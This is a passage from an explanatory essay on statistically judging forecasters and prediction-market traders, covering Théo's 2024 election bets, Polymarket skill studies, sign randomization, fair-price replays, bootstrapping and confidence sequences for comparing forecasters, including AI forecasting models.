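Théo's private polls add evidence about his method. He thought ordinary polls missed some Trump supporters because they avoided pollsters or hid their preference, and that their neighbors might reveal them. He paid the polling company YouGov to ask swing-state voters both how they would vote and how their neighbors would. In Michigan, Harris led by 49% to 46% on the usual question, but respondents expected their neighbors to favor Trump by 52% to 37%. Answers about neighbors were almost the same in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Théo had bet $30 million before he commissioned the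 polls, and he bet the other $50 million after seeing the results.

A poll predicts a margin as well as a winner, so we can measure how far off it was. YouGov later compared both questions with the results in those three states and North Carolina. The neighbor question predicted the right winner in all four states, and the usual question did in two. But the neighbor question overestimated Trump's support so much that the actual result fell outside its 95% interval in every state, while the usual question's interval always contained it. YouGov concluded that the neighbor question "just happened" to land on the right side of some very close results.

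Théo's own calculation is also doubtful because it treats three closely related results as nearly independent. He took Trump's chance as 60% in each of the three northern states and reasoned that Harris, who needed all three, had at most a 10% chance of winning them, which gave Trump a 90% chance of the presidency. If the states were independent, Harris's chance would be 0.4³, or about 6%. But polls often err in the same direction in similar states. If the three states always went the same way, Harris's chance would be 40% and Trump's would be 60%, close to the market price.

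He also seems to have confused vote shares with probabilities. He said his neighbor polls "aligned perfectly" with market prices that gave Trump a 55% to 60% chance in each state. The polls gave Trump about 58% of the two-party vote, but a candidate with that share is almost certain to win the state.

Trying the method in other elections is a better test of it. A related question asks what percentage of a respondent's friends, family and acquaintances will vote for each candidate. In *Why Traditional Polls Were Wrong About Trump* (CSH, 2025), Mirta Galesic of the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna reports that this question did better than the usual one in eight elections in the US and Europe. In Austria in 2024, it missed the parties' vote shares by an average of 1.9 points, against 3 points for the usual question.

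Neighbor polls have also failed. *Polling by asking people about their neighbors* (2024), a post on the Columbia statistics blog, describes a 2022 poll on the US House races that asked about friends, family and coworkers. It put Republicans 12 to 16 points ahead, far from the result. According to a reader's comment on the post, respondents to a Fox News poll in October 2020 expected their neighbors to favor Trump by 49% to 38%, and Trump lost. If the question always leans Republican, relying on it would have made Théo a large profit in 2024 but a ruinous loss in 2020.

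The post concludes that Théo "got lucky, but it's not just luck", because he had to judge how much to trust the surveys. He told a reporter before the election that Trump would get 49% or 50% of the vote and win six of the seven swing states. Trump got just under 50% and won all seven. Théo's forecast was much closer to the result than the landslide in the neighbor polls, and it is better evidence of his judgment than his profit is.

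### How many outcomes it takes

Suppose a forecaster says 55% on every question that the market prices at 50%, and 55% is the true probability. Under the fair-price null, the share of *n* independent questions that the forecaster wins has a standard deviation of 0.5/√*n*. A one-sided test at the 5% level rejects the null if the share is at least 1.645 standard deviations above 50%. For the test to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the edge, the true rate has to be another 0.84 standard deviations higher. So

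0.05 = (1.645 + 0.84) × 0.5/√*n*,

which gives an *n* of about 620. At one independent bet a week, this takes twelve years.

It takes about 2,450 questions to show that the forecaster's expected Brier score is better than the market's. The expected advantage is 0.05², or 0.0025 per question. By MacKay's formula, the difference in scores has a standard deviation of 2 × 0.05 × √(0.55 × 0.45), or 0.04975. The required number of questions is (2.486 × 0.04975/0.0025)², where 2.486 is the sum of the same two multipliers before rounding.

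Both tests use the same win count but different thresholds. Rejecting the fair-price null requires a win rate convincingly above 50%. Showing that the forecaster beat the market's Brier score requires one convincingly above 52.5%, because below that, 50% is closer to the truth than 55% is. The true rate of 55% is half as far from 52.5% as from 50%, and halving a gap roughly quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it.

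If the true rate were 52%, the forecaster would gain an average of $4 on every $100 bet, and enough bets would lead us to reject the null hypothesis that the market's prices were fair. Yet the market's 50% would still be a better forecast than the forecaster's own. Someone who wants to copy the trades needs to test only whether they beat fair prices, but someone who wants to rely on the forecaster's probabilities needs to test whether they are more accurate than the market's.

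Larger edges take fewer questions to detect. With a ten-point edge, about 150 questions are enough to reject the null hypothesis that the prices are fair. But luck can outweigh skill for longer than most people expect. MacKay calculates that over 100 even-odds questions, a forecaster whose probabilities are always off by ten points has a 16% chance of outscoring someone who knows the true probabilities, and a 2% chance over 400.

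These numbers are for independent questions. If the questions come in clusters of ten with ρ = 0.5, the forecaster needs about 340 clusters, or 3,400 questions, to match 620 independent ones. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026), which examines rankings of AI models that forecast time series, handles this clustering by counting the sources of the test data instead of the individual tests. It then calculates the smallest difference between two models that a 5% test would detect 80% of the time.

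Tournaments are usually too short to detect small edges. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) used 202 questions from a Metaculus tournament to test whether language models forecast better after deliberating. To be detected 80% of the time, a change in log score had to be at least 0.023 to 0.061 per question, depending on the setup. The hypothetical trader's five-point edge would be worth 0.005 per question.

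Comparing forecasters question by question helps because some questions are hard for everyone. Separate margins of error around each forecaster's average treat that shared difficulty as noise. Taking the difference between forecasters on each question first removes much of this noise. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, notes that this method can detect a forecaster who is always 1% closer to the outcome than a rival, which would be hard to do with separate margins of error.

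### Questions that have not resolved

A question such as "Will this happen by December 31?" can resolve Yes on any day but usually can't resolve No until the deadline has passed, so a grader who checks early will see too many Yes answers.

Suppose a hundred questions open on January 1, each about whether an event will happen by the end of the year. Each event has a 20% chance, and those that happen are spread evenly over the year. One forecaster says 20% every time and another says 60%. By the end of June, about ten questions have resolved, all of them Yes. On those ten, the first forecaster has a Brier score of 0.64 and the second has 0.16. By the end of the year, 20 have resolved Yes and 80 No, and the first forecaster has a score of 0.16 and the second has 0.32.

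Early results are especially misleading where most questions resolve No. According to *Whether Is Not When*, 74% of the Yes/No markets that had settled on Polymarket by September 2026 resolved No.

The bias runs the other way when the question is whether something will last. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so anyone who saw in 2025 that the question had already resolved could deduce that the answer was No. The researchers found the same flaw in tests of language models on past questions. At least 3.8% of the questions in one collection had resolved early, and at least 10% in another were trivial to answer for a similar reason.

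The proposed remedy is to keep only the questions for which a grader could by now have checked every possible answer. A question with a deadline is therefore included only once the deadline has passed, instead of as soon as it resolves. A question about whether a civil war will start before 2036 is left out until 2036, even if the war starts in 2024. Under this rule, some forecasts of AI milestones may not be scored for decades.

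Trading accounts have a similar problem. Someone who bought No on all hundred questions would have ten losses and no wins at the end of June. A grader could value the open contracts at their current prices, but that assumes the prices are right, which is what the grader is trying to test.

### Many forecasts of one outcome

A forecaster who updates a probability every day for a hundred days has made a hundred forecasts of one outcome. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (2018) describes a competition for the US intelligence agencies that asked for daily updates on hundreds of questions. *Whether Is Not When* also uses daily forecasts, with 12,573 readings from Polymarket prices, but it measures their uncertainty by resampling only 45 storylines, such as the confrontation between the US and Iran.

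A grader can average the daily scores on each question and count that average once. But questions tend to get easier to forecast as the answer approaches, so someone who joins in the last week can outscore someone who was on the right side for months. *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments* therefore counts timing as well as accuracy in a forecast's quality. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, estimate skill with a model that accounts for how long before resolution each forecast was made. A simpler fix is to compare each forecast with the market price on the same day, so that latecomers gain nothing by repeating the price.

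Averaging also distorts incentives when a question can resolve early. Suppose a question will stay open for 100 days unless the event happens first, and a forecaster sees a 10% chance that it happens today and almost none after that. If it happens today, today's forecast makes up the whole average. If it doesn't, today's forecast makes up only a hundredth of it. A forecaster who says *r* today therefore expects an average Brier score of

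0.1(1 − *r*)² + 0.9*r*²/100,

which is lowest when *r* is about 92%. The daily scores are proper, but their average isn't. Dividing the total by the planned 100 days, whenever the question resolves, makes 10% the best answer again.

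## Simulating what luck alone would produce

Under the fair-price null hypothesis, each contract pays out with a probability equal to its price. A grader who has grouped a trader's bets into events can simulate their outcomes thousands of times at those odds and count how often the simulated returns are at least as high as the trader's.

### Replaying the record at market prices

The grader keeps every bet as the trader made it, with the same contract, price and stake. In each replay, a computer draws a random outcome for every event and adds up the profit. A contract bought at 0.05 pays out in 5% of replays. The p-value is the share of replays that earn at least as much as the trader did.

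The forty-bet record is simple enough to solve without a computer. If the long shot wins, it earns $1,900, and the even bets need to add $100. That takes at least 20 wins out of 39, which happens half the time. If the long shot loses $100, the even bets need to make $2,100. That takes at least 30 wins out of 39, which has a probability of 0.00053. The chance of making $2,000 or more at fair prices is therefore

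0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.00053 ≈ 0.026.

In 10,000 replays, luck would match the trader about 255 times, give or take 16.

A common shortcut is to skip the simulation and assume that total profit follows a bell curve. The variance of the record is 580,000, so the standard deviation is about $762, and a profit of $2,000 is 2.63 standard deviations above zero. Under a bell curve, the probability of a result at least that good is 0.004, about a sixth of the true figure.

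The bell curve works well for a total made up of many small independent parts, but here the long shot alone accounts for a third of the variance. The true distribution has two humps, one around −$100 for the 95% of replays in which the long shot loses and one around $1,900 for the 5% in which it wins. The trader's $2,000 profit is near the middle of the smaller hump, where the bell curve puts almost no probability. The bell curve is much more accurate for less extreme profits. It gives a 9.5% chance of making at least $1,000, and the exact figure is 9.9%.

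Bets that depend on the same event have to win or lose together in the replays. Suppose the 39 even bets came from only eight events, seven with five bets each and one with four, and all the bets within an event went the same way. The trader could still have won 20 and lost 19. But a trader with no skill would make $2,000 or more 8.4% of the time, because winning six or seven events can earn $2,100 without the long shot. When outcomes are related but not identical, the grader has to make an assumption about how strongly they are correlated.

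The result also depends on which measure the grader uses. If the grader scores against the market by log score instead of profit, 12% of luck-only replays match the trader. By Brier score, 38% do. If the long shot loses, a replay needs 24 wins on the even bets to match the trader's log score, but only 21 to match the Brier score. Profit gives the smallest p-value because it gives the long shot the most weight.

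When the trader's probabilities are known, the log score is the best choice. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, when choosing between two exact hypotheses, no test with the same rate of false alarms detects the alternative more often than one based on the likelihood ratio. Here the hypotheses are the market's prices and the trader's probabilities, so the 12% is a better guide than the 2.6%. The 12% is lower than the 55% limit from Ville's inequality because it assumes that the trader fixed the number of bets in advance, while Ville's limit also covers a trader who stops at the best moment.

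### Reversing the bets at random

Replaying a record at fair prices is harder when the trader bought and sold before the events resolved, because the grader has to simulate the price path as well as the outcome. Sign randomization avoids this by keeping the real prices and outcomes and randomizing only which side the trader took.

For each event, the computer simulates a coin toss. On heads, it leaves the trader's bets on that event alone. On tails, it swaps purchases and sales, keeping the same prices and numbers of contracts, which turns a profit into an equal loss and a loss into an equal profit. The computer adds up the results over all events and repeats the whole process thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these repetitions whose total matches or beats the trader's actual profit.

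Reversing all the bets on an event together prevents related bets from counting as separate successes. Théo, for example, won five related bets on Donald Trump. If the computer reversed each bet separately, one re-run in 32 would match his profit, for a p-value of 0.03. If it reversed all five together, the p-value would be 0.5.

In the forty-bet record, the trader bought 2,000 long-shot contracts at 5 cents and made $1,900. A trader who sold them at that price would have lost $1,900. Half of the re-runs start with the $1,900 profit, and in half of those the even bets add at least the remaining $100. In the other re-runs the long shot loses $1,900, so the even bets would have to make $3,900, which requires winning all 39 of them. The p-value is 0.25.

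At fair prices the long shot had one chance in twenty of winning, but in sign randomization it has one chance in two of being on the winning side. So the p-value is about 0.5 × 0.5 instead of 0.05 × 0.5. A single big win counts as weaker evidence of skill under sign randomization, but only because the method ignores how unlikely the win was.

### Testing every account on Polymarket

Gomez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung applied sign randomization to Polymarket's trading history in an April 2026 working paper, *Prediction Market Accuracy: Crowd Wisdom or Informed Minority?* Their data covered 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025. According to Nechepurenko's detailed description of the method, they re-ran each account's history 10,000 times and sorted the accounts into five groups.

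| Group | How they defined it | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled winners | p-value below 0.05 | 3.14% |
| Lucky winners | Made a profit, but not a significant one | 29.0% |
| Unlucky losers | Lost money, but not significantly | 61.4% |
| Unskilled losers | p-value above 0.95 | 6.4% |
| Market makers | Offered to trade on both sides | 0.1% |

Skilled winners and market makers together took more than 30% of all gains, and lucky winners took the rest.

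To check whether the skill was real, the researchers classified accounts on one set of events and tested them again on another. Of the accounts that counted as skilled on the first set, 44% also counted as skilled on the second. The figure is about 10% for mutual fund managers, and luck alone would give about 5%.

Large profits were a poor sign of skill. The Jerusalem Post reports that only 12% of the biggest winners by profit did significantly better than their own random re-runs. Some of the other 88% may still have been skilled, because when one win is larger than everything else in an account, sign randomization treats it as a single coin toss, and nearly all the evidence has to come from the rest of the record. About 60% of the lucky winners lost money on a separate set of events, compared with 68% of all accounts overall, so an insignificant profit seems to be little help in predicting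 how a trader will do next.

The skilled group also includes people who may not be good forecasters. IAQF's *Prediction Market Accuracy* (2026), a seminar announcement for the study, says that skilled traders react to public news when it arrives, trade against the crowd's mistakes and remove inconsistencies between prices. Someone who buys Yes at 48 cents and No on the same question at 50 cents makes 2 cents whatever happens. Reversing both purchases would lose 2 cents, so an account that makes the original pair of purchases in ten equal-sized events gets a p-value of about 0.001 without forecasting anything.

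Patience can also be mistaken for foresight. Akey and colleagues found that successful Polymarket traders tend to use limit orders, where they set a price and wait for someone to accept it, while unsuccessful traders tend to accept the prices on offer. Waiting to buy below fair value is profitable on average, but anyone who copies the trade a minute later may have to pay more.

### Why favorites pass and long shots fail

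A trader who makes 40 independent $100 bets on contracts priced at 0.95 and wins them all earns $5.26 per bet, or $211 in total. At fair prices this happens 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%, of the time, so it is hardly surprising. But suppose each re-run reverses every bet's profit with probability 1/2. A re-run then matches the trader's total only if it reverses none of the bets, which has probability 1/2⁴⁰, or about 10⁻¹². A set of 10,000 re-runs would almost certainly contain no match.

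Results for four invented records show how far apart the two methods can be.

| Record, with $100 on each bet | p-value at fair prices | p-value by sign randomization |
|---|---|---|
| The forty-bet record | 0.026 | 0.25 |
| 40 wins out of 40 at 0.95 | 0.13 | 10⁻¹² |
| 39 wins out of 40 at 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 4 wins out of 12 at 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.063 |

A single loss moves the favorite buyer's record from highly significant to not significant, because it cancels the profit on nineteen wins. The last trader has the most impressive record if prices are fair, but it doesn't reach the 5% threshold under sign randomization. That test treats the trader's four wins as coin tosses, and the chance that all four come up positive is one in sixteen, or 6.25%.

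Sign randomization gives these odd results because its null hypothesis is that the trader chose sides by tossing a coin. Nechepurenko calls the test well calibrated, which is true for a trader who does choose that way. But a trader who always buys favorites wins most bets even if every price is right. A small p-value is therefore evidence against random choice of sides, but it doesn't show that the trader had an edge.

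The problem is worst for short records. The study's minimum was ten events. Someone who buys a fairly priced 95-cent contract in each of ten events wins them all 60% of the time. If the stakes are equal, the p-value is then 1/1,024, and the account counts as skilled. Someone who buys a fairly priced 5-cent contract in each of ten events loses them all 60% of the time and counts as an unskilled loser. As Nechepurenko describes the procedure, the re-runs keep each trade's price fixed and reverse its direction, without adjusting for whether the trader bought a favorite or a long shot.

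The Jerusalem Post reports that Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made $70,000 on $440,000 of bets against unlikely events. That 16% return is much more than fair prices would give on average, so he may well have had an edge. But someone who copied his strategy at prices that left no expected profit would also do well on a sign-randomization test.

Replaying the bets with each price treated as the true probability handles favorites better, though it depends on the prices being right. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that Polymarket purchases at 90 cents or more earned 0.83 cents per dollar. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2025) also found small positive returns on high-priced Kalshi contracts. If a 95-cent contract earns 0.83% on average, its true probability is about 95.8%, and the chance of 40 wins in a row is 18% instead of the 13% implied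 by the price. The grader can simulate from these corrected probabilities to avoid mistaking a general flaw in prices for one trader's skill.

Correcting the long shot's probability matters little for the forty-bet record. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe estimated two returns for purchases below 10 cents, a loss and a small gain, and adjusting by either one gives a p-value between 0.021 and 0.027.

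### Nechepurenko's objections

Nechepurenko argues that the study measures something narrower than general skill. The re-runs keep the trader's events, markets, stakes and timing, so a low p-value means the trader chose the right side unusually often, or on unusually large bets, within the markets they entered. It does not show how they would have done in the markets they avoided, a problem covered in a later section.

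He also objects to pooling subjects that call for different kinds of knowledge. Sports made up 35% of the trading volume in the study, politics 36% and cryptocurrency 19%. A basketball bettor who reads injury reports quickly, a weather modeler and someone with secret military information could all count as skilled winners. That label is of little use for deciding whose political forecasts to trust if the trader earned it on basketball.

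Testing each subject separately would help, but it leaves less evidence for each test. Nechepurenko gives the example of an account with fifteen events, only two of them about geopolitics. With two events the smallest possible p-value is 1/4, so the trader could be right both times and still fail the test.

The same arithmetic explains his objection about accounts with few events. One event can't produce a p-value below 0.5, however good the trade was. Three accounts made $626,484 between them by betting on the fall of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and one of them may belong to a soldier whom US prosecutors have charged with insider trading. The study classes all three as lucky winners only because the test had too little data to rule out luck.

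Disputes over how a question resolves can also distort the labels. One Polymarket contract, with $269 million of trading, was on whether US forces would enter Iran by April 30, 2026. After a rescue operation there early that month, traders pushed the price close to zero because they thought the operation didn't count, but the contract resolved Yes. Nechepurenko points out that the test counts the buyers of No as wrong, although they had followed the news and misjudged only how the rules would apply.

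### How many accounts could have passed

About 5% of accounts that choose sides at random will get a p-value below 0.05, so a list of skilled winners always includes some lucky ones. The number of lucky ones depends on how many accounts were tested. The 54,477 skilled winners are 3.14% of all accounts (roughly 1.73 million), including those too small to test.

If 200,000 accounts were eligible and none had any skill, about 10,000 would pass by luck, less than a fifth of the 54,477. With a million eligible accounts, about 50,000 would pass, and luck could explain nearly the whole list. Nechepurenko doesn't say how many accounts were eligible, and descriptions of the rule differ. He says an account needed at least ten events, while LeCompte (2026), in *Wisdom of a Few?*, says at least ten trades. The difference matters because ten trades on one election amount to only one independent test of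 skill.

The 5% is probably too high for ordinary users. People who accept the prices on offer pay slightly more than fair value, so they lose on average and pass less often than people who trade at fair prices. People who buy favorites pass more often. Without knowing how many accounts of each type there were, we can't work out the number of lucky passes from the 3.14%.

The 44% of skilled winners who stayed skilled on other events let us estimate how many had real skill without knowing how many accounts were eligible. Suppose the accounts that passed the first test were a mix of lucky ones, which pass again 5% of the time, and skilled ones, which always pass again. For 44% to pass twice, 41% must be skilled, since 0.41 × 1 + 0.59 × 0.05 ≈ 0.44. If skilled accounts pass again only 80% of the time, the share rises to 52%. On these assumptions, at least two in five of the skilled winners have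 real skill.

By this estimate, as few as 1.3% of all accounts could be persistently skilled. Gomez-Cram writes in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that about 3% of accounts earn profits persistently, but that is the share that passed on the first set of events. More than half of those accounts failed on the second set, although some may have been skilled but had too few events to show it.

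The estimate also assumes that unskilled accounts pass again only 5% of the time, which is far too low for favorite buyers. A trader with no edge who buys fairly priced 95-cent contracts in ten events passes 60% of the time, and has the same chance of passing again in ten more events. That repeat rate is higher than the one the study found among its skilled winners, even though it reflects only a habit of buying favorites. With twenty events in each set, it falls to 36%.

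How much this inflates the 44% depends on how many accounts have such a habit. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe identified the 10% of accounts with the strongest past tendency to buy favorites. In the following month, these accounts made 15.1% of all high-priced purchases, so the habit seems to persist somewhat. They also earned less than other buyers of favorites, which suggests that the habit isn't a sign of skill.

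Another weakness is that the researchers chose the held-out events at random from the same three years, so closely related events could end up in both sets. Someone who bet heavily on Trump in 2024 might have won on the presidency in one set and on a swing state in the other, and this single success would look like a repeated one. Testing on a later period would reduce this problem. Akey and colleagues found only modest month-to-month persistence.

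Price movements after the trades are better evidence of skill. Gomez-Cram writes that the skilled group's trades predict future prices as well as final outcomes. Buying favorites at fair prices can't do that, because a fair price doesn't rise or fall on average. So the group as a whole probably knows something the rest of the market doesn't, although this doesn't show which members have that knowledge.

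A grader can judge one account by replaying its bets at fair prices and seeing whether it still passes. Polymarket's trades are public, so this doesn't require the study's own data. Gomez-Cram and colleagues had not released their code or the list of accounts they judged to be skilled when Nechepurenko revised his critique in May 2026.

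## Bootstrapping a record with one dominant bet

The bootstrap treats a trader's record as a small sample of all the bets the trader might have made. It draws new records from that sample to see how much the result depends on which bets the record contains. Replaying a record at fair prices shows what luck could do only if the prices were right, but the bootstrap doesn't use prices. The statistician Bradley Efron introduced the method in 1979, and researchers now routinely use it to put margins of error around forecasting scores.

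### Redrawing the forty bets

To bootstrap the hypothetical trader's record, a computer picks one of the forty bets at random, notes its profit and puts the bet back. It does this forty times, so the new record is as long as the real one, but some bets appear more than once and others not at all. The computer adds up the profits and repeats the procedure, usually about 10,000 times. The middle 95% of these totals is the bootstrap interval.

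Each pick misses the long shot with probability 39/40, so a resample omits it altogether with probability (39/40)⁴⁰, or 36%.

| Copies of the long shot in the resample | Share of resamples | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | $103 |
| One | 37% | $2,000 |
| Two | 19% | $3,897 |
| Three or more | 8% | $5,795 or higher |

Among resamples with the same number of copies of the long shot, the random draw of even bets moves the profit by about $600 either way. Each extra copy of the long shot adds about $1,900, so the distribution has separate humps. About 18% of resamples show no profit, and nearly all of these lack the long shot. The 95% interval runs from about −$800 to $6,400. The top of the interval comes mostly from resamples that contain the winning long shot three or more times, although the trader made only one such bet.

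### Outcomes the record doesn't contain

The 18% shows how easily the profit disappears when some bets drop out. It isn't the probability that the trader lacks skill, and it isn't a p-value, because the resampling isn't done under the assumption that prices were fair.

The long shot won, so it wins every time the computer draws it. Resamples differ in how many copies they contain, but the copies never lose, even though the market price implied a 95% chance of losing. If the long shot had lost, the trader would have broken even, and the interval would have run from about −$1,200 to $1,200, with no sign that one of the bets could earn $1,900.

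At fair prices, the standard deviation of the trader's profit is $762. The bootstrap estimate is $1,975 if the long shot wins and about $632 if it loses. Over many such records the estimated variance would be about right on average, but in any one record the estimated spread is either far too wide or somewhat too narrow.

The problem is worse for a trader who buys only long shots. Someone who makes forty independent $100 bets at a fair price of 5 cents loses them all 13% of the time. Every resample then loses $4,000, so the interval has zero width, as if the trader were certain to lose every bet. For this trader, a 95% bootstrap interval contains the true average profit of zero only about 87% of the time.

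### Bootstrapping the scores

The same procedure works on scores. The grader subtracts the market's log score from the trader's for each bet, then resamples the forty differences.

| Trader's advantage over the market | Observed total | 95% bootstrap interval | Resamples with no advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | $2,000 | −$800 to $6,400 | 18% |
| Log score | 0.60 | −1.0 to 2.6 | 31% |
| Brier score | 0.045 | −0.6 to 0.7 | 47% |

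An extra copy of the long shot in a resample adds only about 0.7 to the log score, and luck on the even bets moves the score by about 0.6, so the humps in the bootstrap distribution merge into one. As a likelihood ratio, the interval runs from about 0.37 to 13, so the record is compatible with a trader who is much worse or much better than the market.

### When more data doesn't help

Some distributions produce extreme values so often that their variance is infinite, and the variance measured in a sample keeps growing with more data. Athreya (1987), in *Bootstrap of the Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, proved that for a broad class of such distributions, the bootstrap distribution of the mean stays random however large the sample is. Two analysts could each collect a million observations from the same source and still get different margins of error. Hall (1990), in *Asymptotic Properties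 of the Bootstrap for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, showed that a few extreme observations determine the bootstrap result in these cases. The forty-bet record has a mild form of the problem, since its estimated spread is $1,975 or $632 depending on one outcome.

Athreya's result doesn't apply directly to binary contracts, because their payoffs are bounded. A $100 stake at 5 cents can't win more than $1,900, so the variance is finite and the bootstrap works in large samples. But the sample size needed depends on the price. Someone who makes 200 fair bets at 5 cents has about one chance in 28,000 of winning none of them. At 1 cent, the chance is 13%, about the same as for 40 bets at 5 cents.

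One way to fix the bootstrap is to draw fewer bets in each resample than the record contains. Bickel, Gotze and van Zwet (1997), in *Resampling Fewer Than n Observations*, analyze resamples of size *m* from a record of size *n*, where *m* is large but a tiny fraction of *n*. A small resample usually misses the most extreme observation, just as a small new sample from the same source usually would. This method gives the right answer in the known realistic cases where the ordinary bootstrap fails, including Athreya's case.

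Drawing fewer observations is less efficient where the ordinary bootstrap already works, although Bickel and colleagues show how to recover the lost efficiency by extrapolation. According to *Wild Bootstrap of the Sample Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, methods of this kind produce much wider intervals when the data have infinite variance.

Forty bets are too few for this method. If the computer drew samples of six bets without replacement, 15% of the samples would contain the long shot. The grader would then have the spread of six-bet records and would need to assume how that spread changes with the number of bets to say anything about forty. *Scalable semiparametric inference for the means of heavy-tailed distributions* (2016) instead models the extreme values, so that the resamples don't depend only on the few that occurred.

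Binary bets are easier to grade by simulating outcomes than by bootstrapping, because each bet's terms give the profit or loss from either outcome. Drawing outcomes from the market prices gives the fair-price replay. Drawing them from the trader's stated probabilities shows the results to expect if those probabilities were correct. In that case, the trader would make $2,000 or more only about 8% of the time and no profit about 34% of the time.

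### Redrawing events instead of bets

The ordinary bootstrap resamples bets as if they were independent. When several bets depend on the same event, the bootstrap should resample them as a group.

In the earlier example where the 39 even bets came from only eight events, the record has nine clusters, including the long shot. Resampling clusters lowers the lower end of the interval from −$800 to about −$2,300, and 21% of resamples show no profit.

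*What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which ranks language models by the research ideas they propose, made 1,200 comparisons in 200 groups of six. The proposals in each group shared the same background literature. Resampling whole groups instead of single comparisons made the bootstrap intervals 11% to 27% wider. Because interval width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the 1,200 comparisons carried about as much information as 740 to 970 independent ones.

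The right cluster to resample is sometimes the market's creator rather than the event. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) resamples by creator in its study of prediction markets about personal goals, because markets with the same creator often share traders and a way of settling questions.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 language models for the probability that a stock's next-day return would fall in various ranges, using two stocks on each of 50 dates. They then calculated how much a bettor could be sure of winning when a model's probabilities were inconsistent, for example if it gave the range from −1 to 1 a higher probability than the two halves of that range combined. For GPT-OSS-120B, the guaranteed profit averaged 0.21 cents per dollar staked, with a 95% interval of 0.15 to 0.27 cents from 20,000 bootstrap resamples clustered by date.

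Each resample drew whole dates, so both stocks from a date stayed together. Andrews and Sarkar call this conservative because they chose the stocks at random within each date. They used the same method to compare the models' accuracy. Brier scores ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157, and the interval for the difference excluded zero in just 32 of the 105 pairs of models. Some models may also have learned the outcomes in training, which would distort the accuracy comparison.

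A cluster bootstrap needs a reasonable number of clusters. *Macro Control and Capability Evaluation of Black-Box World Models* (2026) had only five clusters to resample, which allows 126 different combinations. It advises reading the result as a descriptive range instead of a confidence interval. Théo's bets on the 2024 election form one or two clusters, so a cluster bootstrap could reveal almost nothing about his skill.

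### Redrawing differences and blocks of time

When two forecasters answered the same questions, the grader should resample the question-by-question differences between their scores, since separate intervals for each forecaster can overlap even when the gap between them is real.

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus model on about 1,500 Polymarket questions. The older version had a Brier score of 0.183 (interval 0.173 to 0.193), and the newer one scored 0.192 (interval 0.181 to 0.203). These intervals mostly overlap, but the interval for the paired difference of 0.009 excluded zero, in favor of the older version. Li and colleagues resampled markets individually, so the interval for the difference is too narrow if some of the questions were related.

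The redrawn differences can also give a p-value. *AIA Forecaster* subtracts the average difference from every question's difference, so that neither forecaster has an overall advantage, and then resamples. The p-value is the share of resamples in which the gap is at least as large as the real one. For the hypothetical trader's log scores, counting only gaps in the trader's favor, it is about 0.28. The fair-price replay gave 0.12 because it used the actual odds of each bet, while the recentered bootstrap estimates the odds from forty outcomes, one of which was a rare win.

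Forecasts can also be related over time. Someone who spends the spring convinced that a war is about to end may make the same mistake on dozens of questions that don't share an event. A block bootstrap divides the record into consecutive blocks, such as quarters, and resamples whole blocks so that runs of related errors stay together. The blocks should be longer than a typical run of errors, but longer blocks leave fewer to draw from, and a two-year record has only eight quarters.

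### Leaving out the best bets

A simpler check is to delete the most profitable bets and see what remains.

| Bets removed | Profit left | Log-score advantage left |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000 | 0.60 |
| Best one | $100 | −0.10 |
| Best two | $0 | −0.19 |
| Best three | −$100 | −0.29 |

Anyone can do this without a computer. If several bets depended on one event, the grader should remove them together.

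Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, applied both checks to Raven-Agent, an AI program that trades on Polymarket. They replayed 42 trades and reported a return of 15.9%, with a bootstrap interval of 3.8% to 30.0%. Removing any one trade left a return between 12.7% and 19.0%, so no single trade produced the profit. However, they redrew and removed individual trades, not whole events. With an equal stake on each trade, the program would have lost 4.7%, so the profit depended on how it sized its bets. Its probabilities on the resolved trades had a Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time.

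Removing the best bets can also make good traders look bad, because it lowers profit regardless of skill. At fair prices, the best bet in the hypothetical trader's record would earn $190 on average, so removing it would leave an average loss of $190. The $100 left after removing the long shot is therefore better than luck would typically produce, though only slightly better than the zero expected in records where the long shot won.

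The check is especially unfair to people who specialize in long shots. Suppose a trader makes forty independent $100 bets at 5 cents on events that really have a 10% chance. The trader's probabilities are far better than the market's, and on average they win four bets and make $4,000. With four wins, removing the best three bets turns that profit into a $1,700 loss. About 22% of such traders would show a loss without their best bet, and 63% would without their best three.

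The opposite strategy, betting on heavy favorites, passes both checks too easily. Someone who stakes $100 on each of forty bets at 95 cents and wins them all makes $211, or $195 without the best three. Every bootstrap resample also earns $211, so the interval has no width. If the prices were fair, about two of the forty bets should have lost, costing $200 in stakes, but neither check can account for losses that aren't in the record.

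A better test for both kinds of trader is to simulate many records assuming the prices were fair, remove the best bets from each simulated record and from the real one, and compare the remaining returns.

### Checking a record continually

A 95% bootstrap interval is meant for a record whose length the grader fixed in advance. People more often look at a trader's record repeatedly, or when the trader is doing well. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, handle this with confidence sequences, which give a new interval after every question. With 95% probability, all of these intervals contain the true value. In their simulation of 10,000 forecasts, the chance that ordinary intervals had missed the true value at least once rose far above 5% and kept rising.

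Here the true value is the average expected difference between two forecasters' scores up to that point. This average can change over time, so the method remains valid even if a forecaster loses their edge. The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality, which also limits the chance that a bettor with no edge ever multiplies their bankroll by a given factor.

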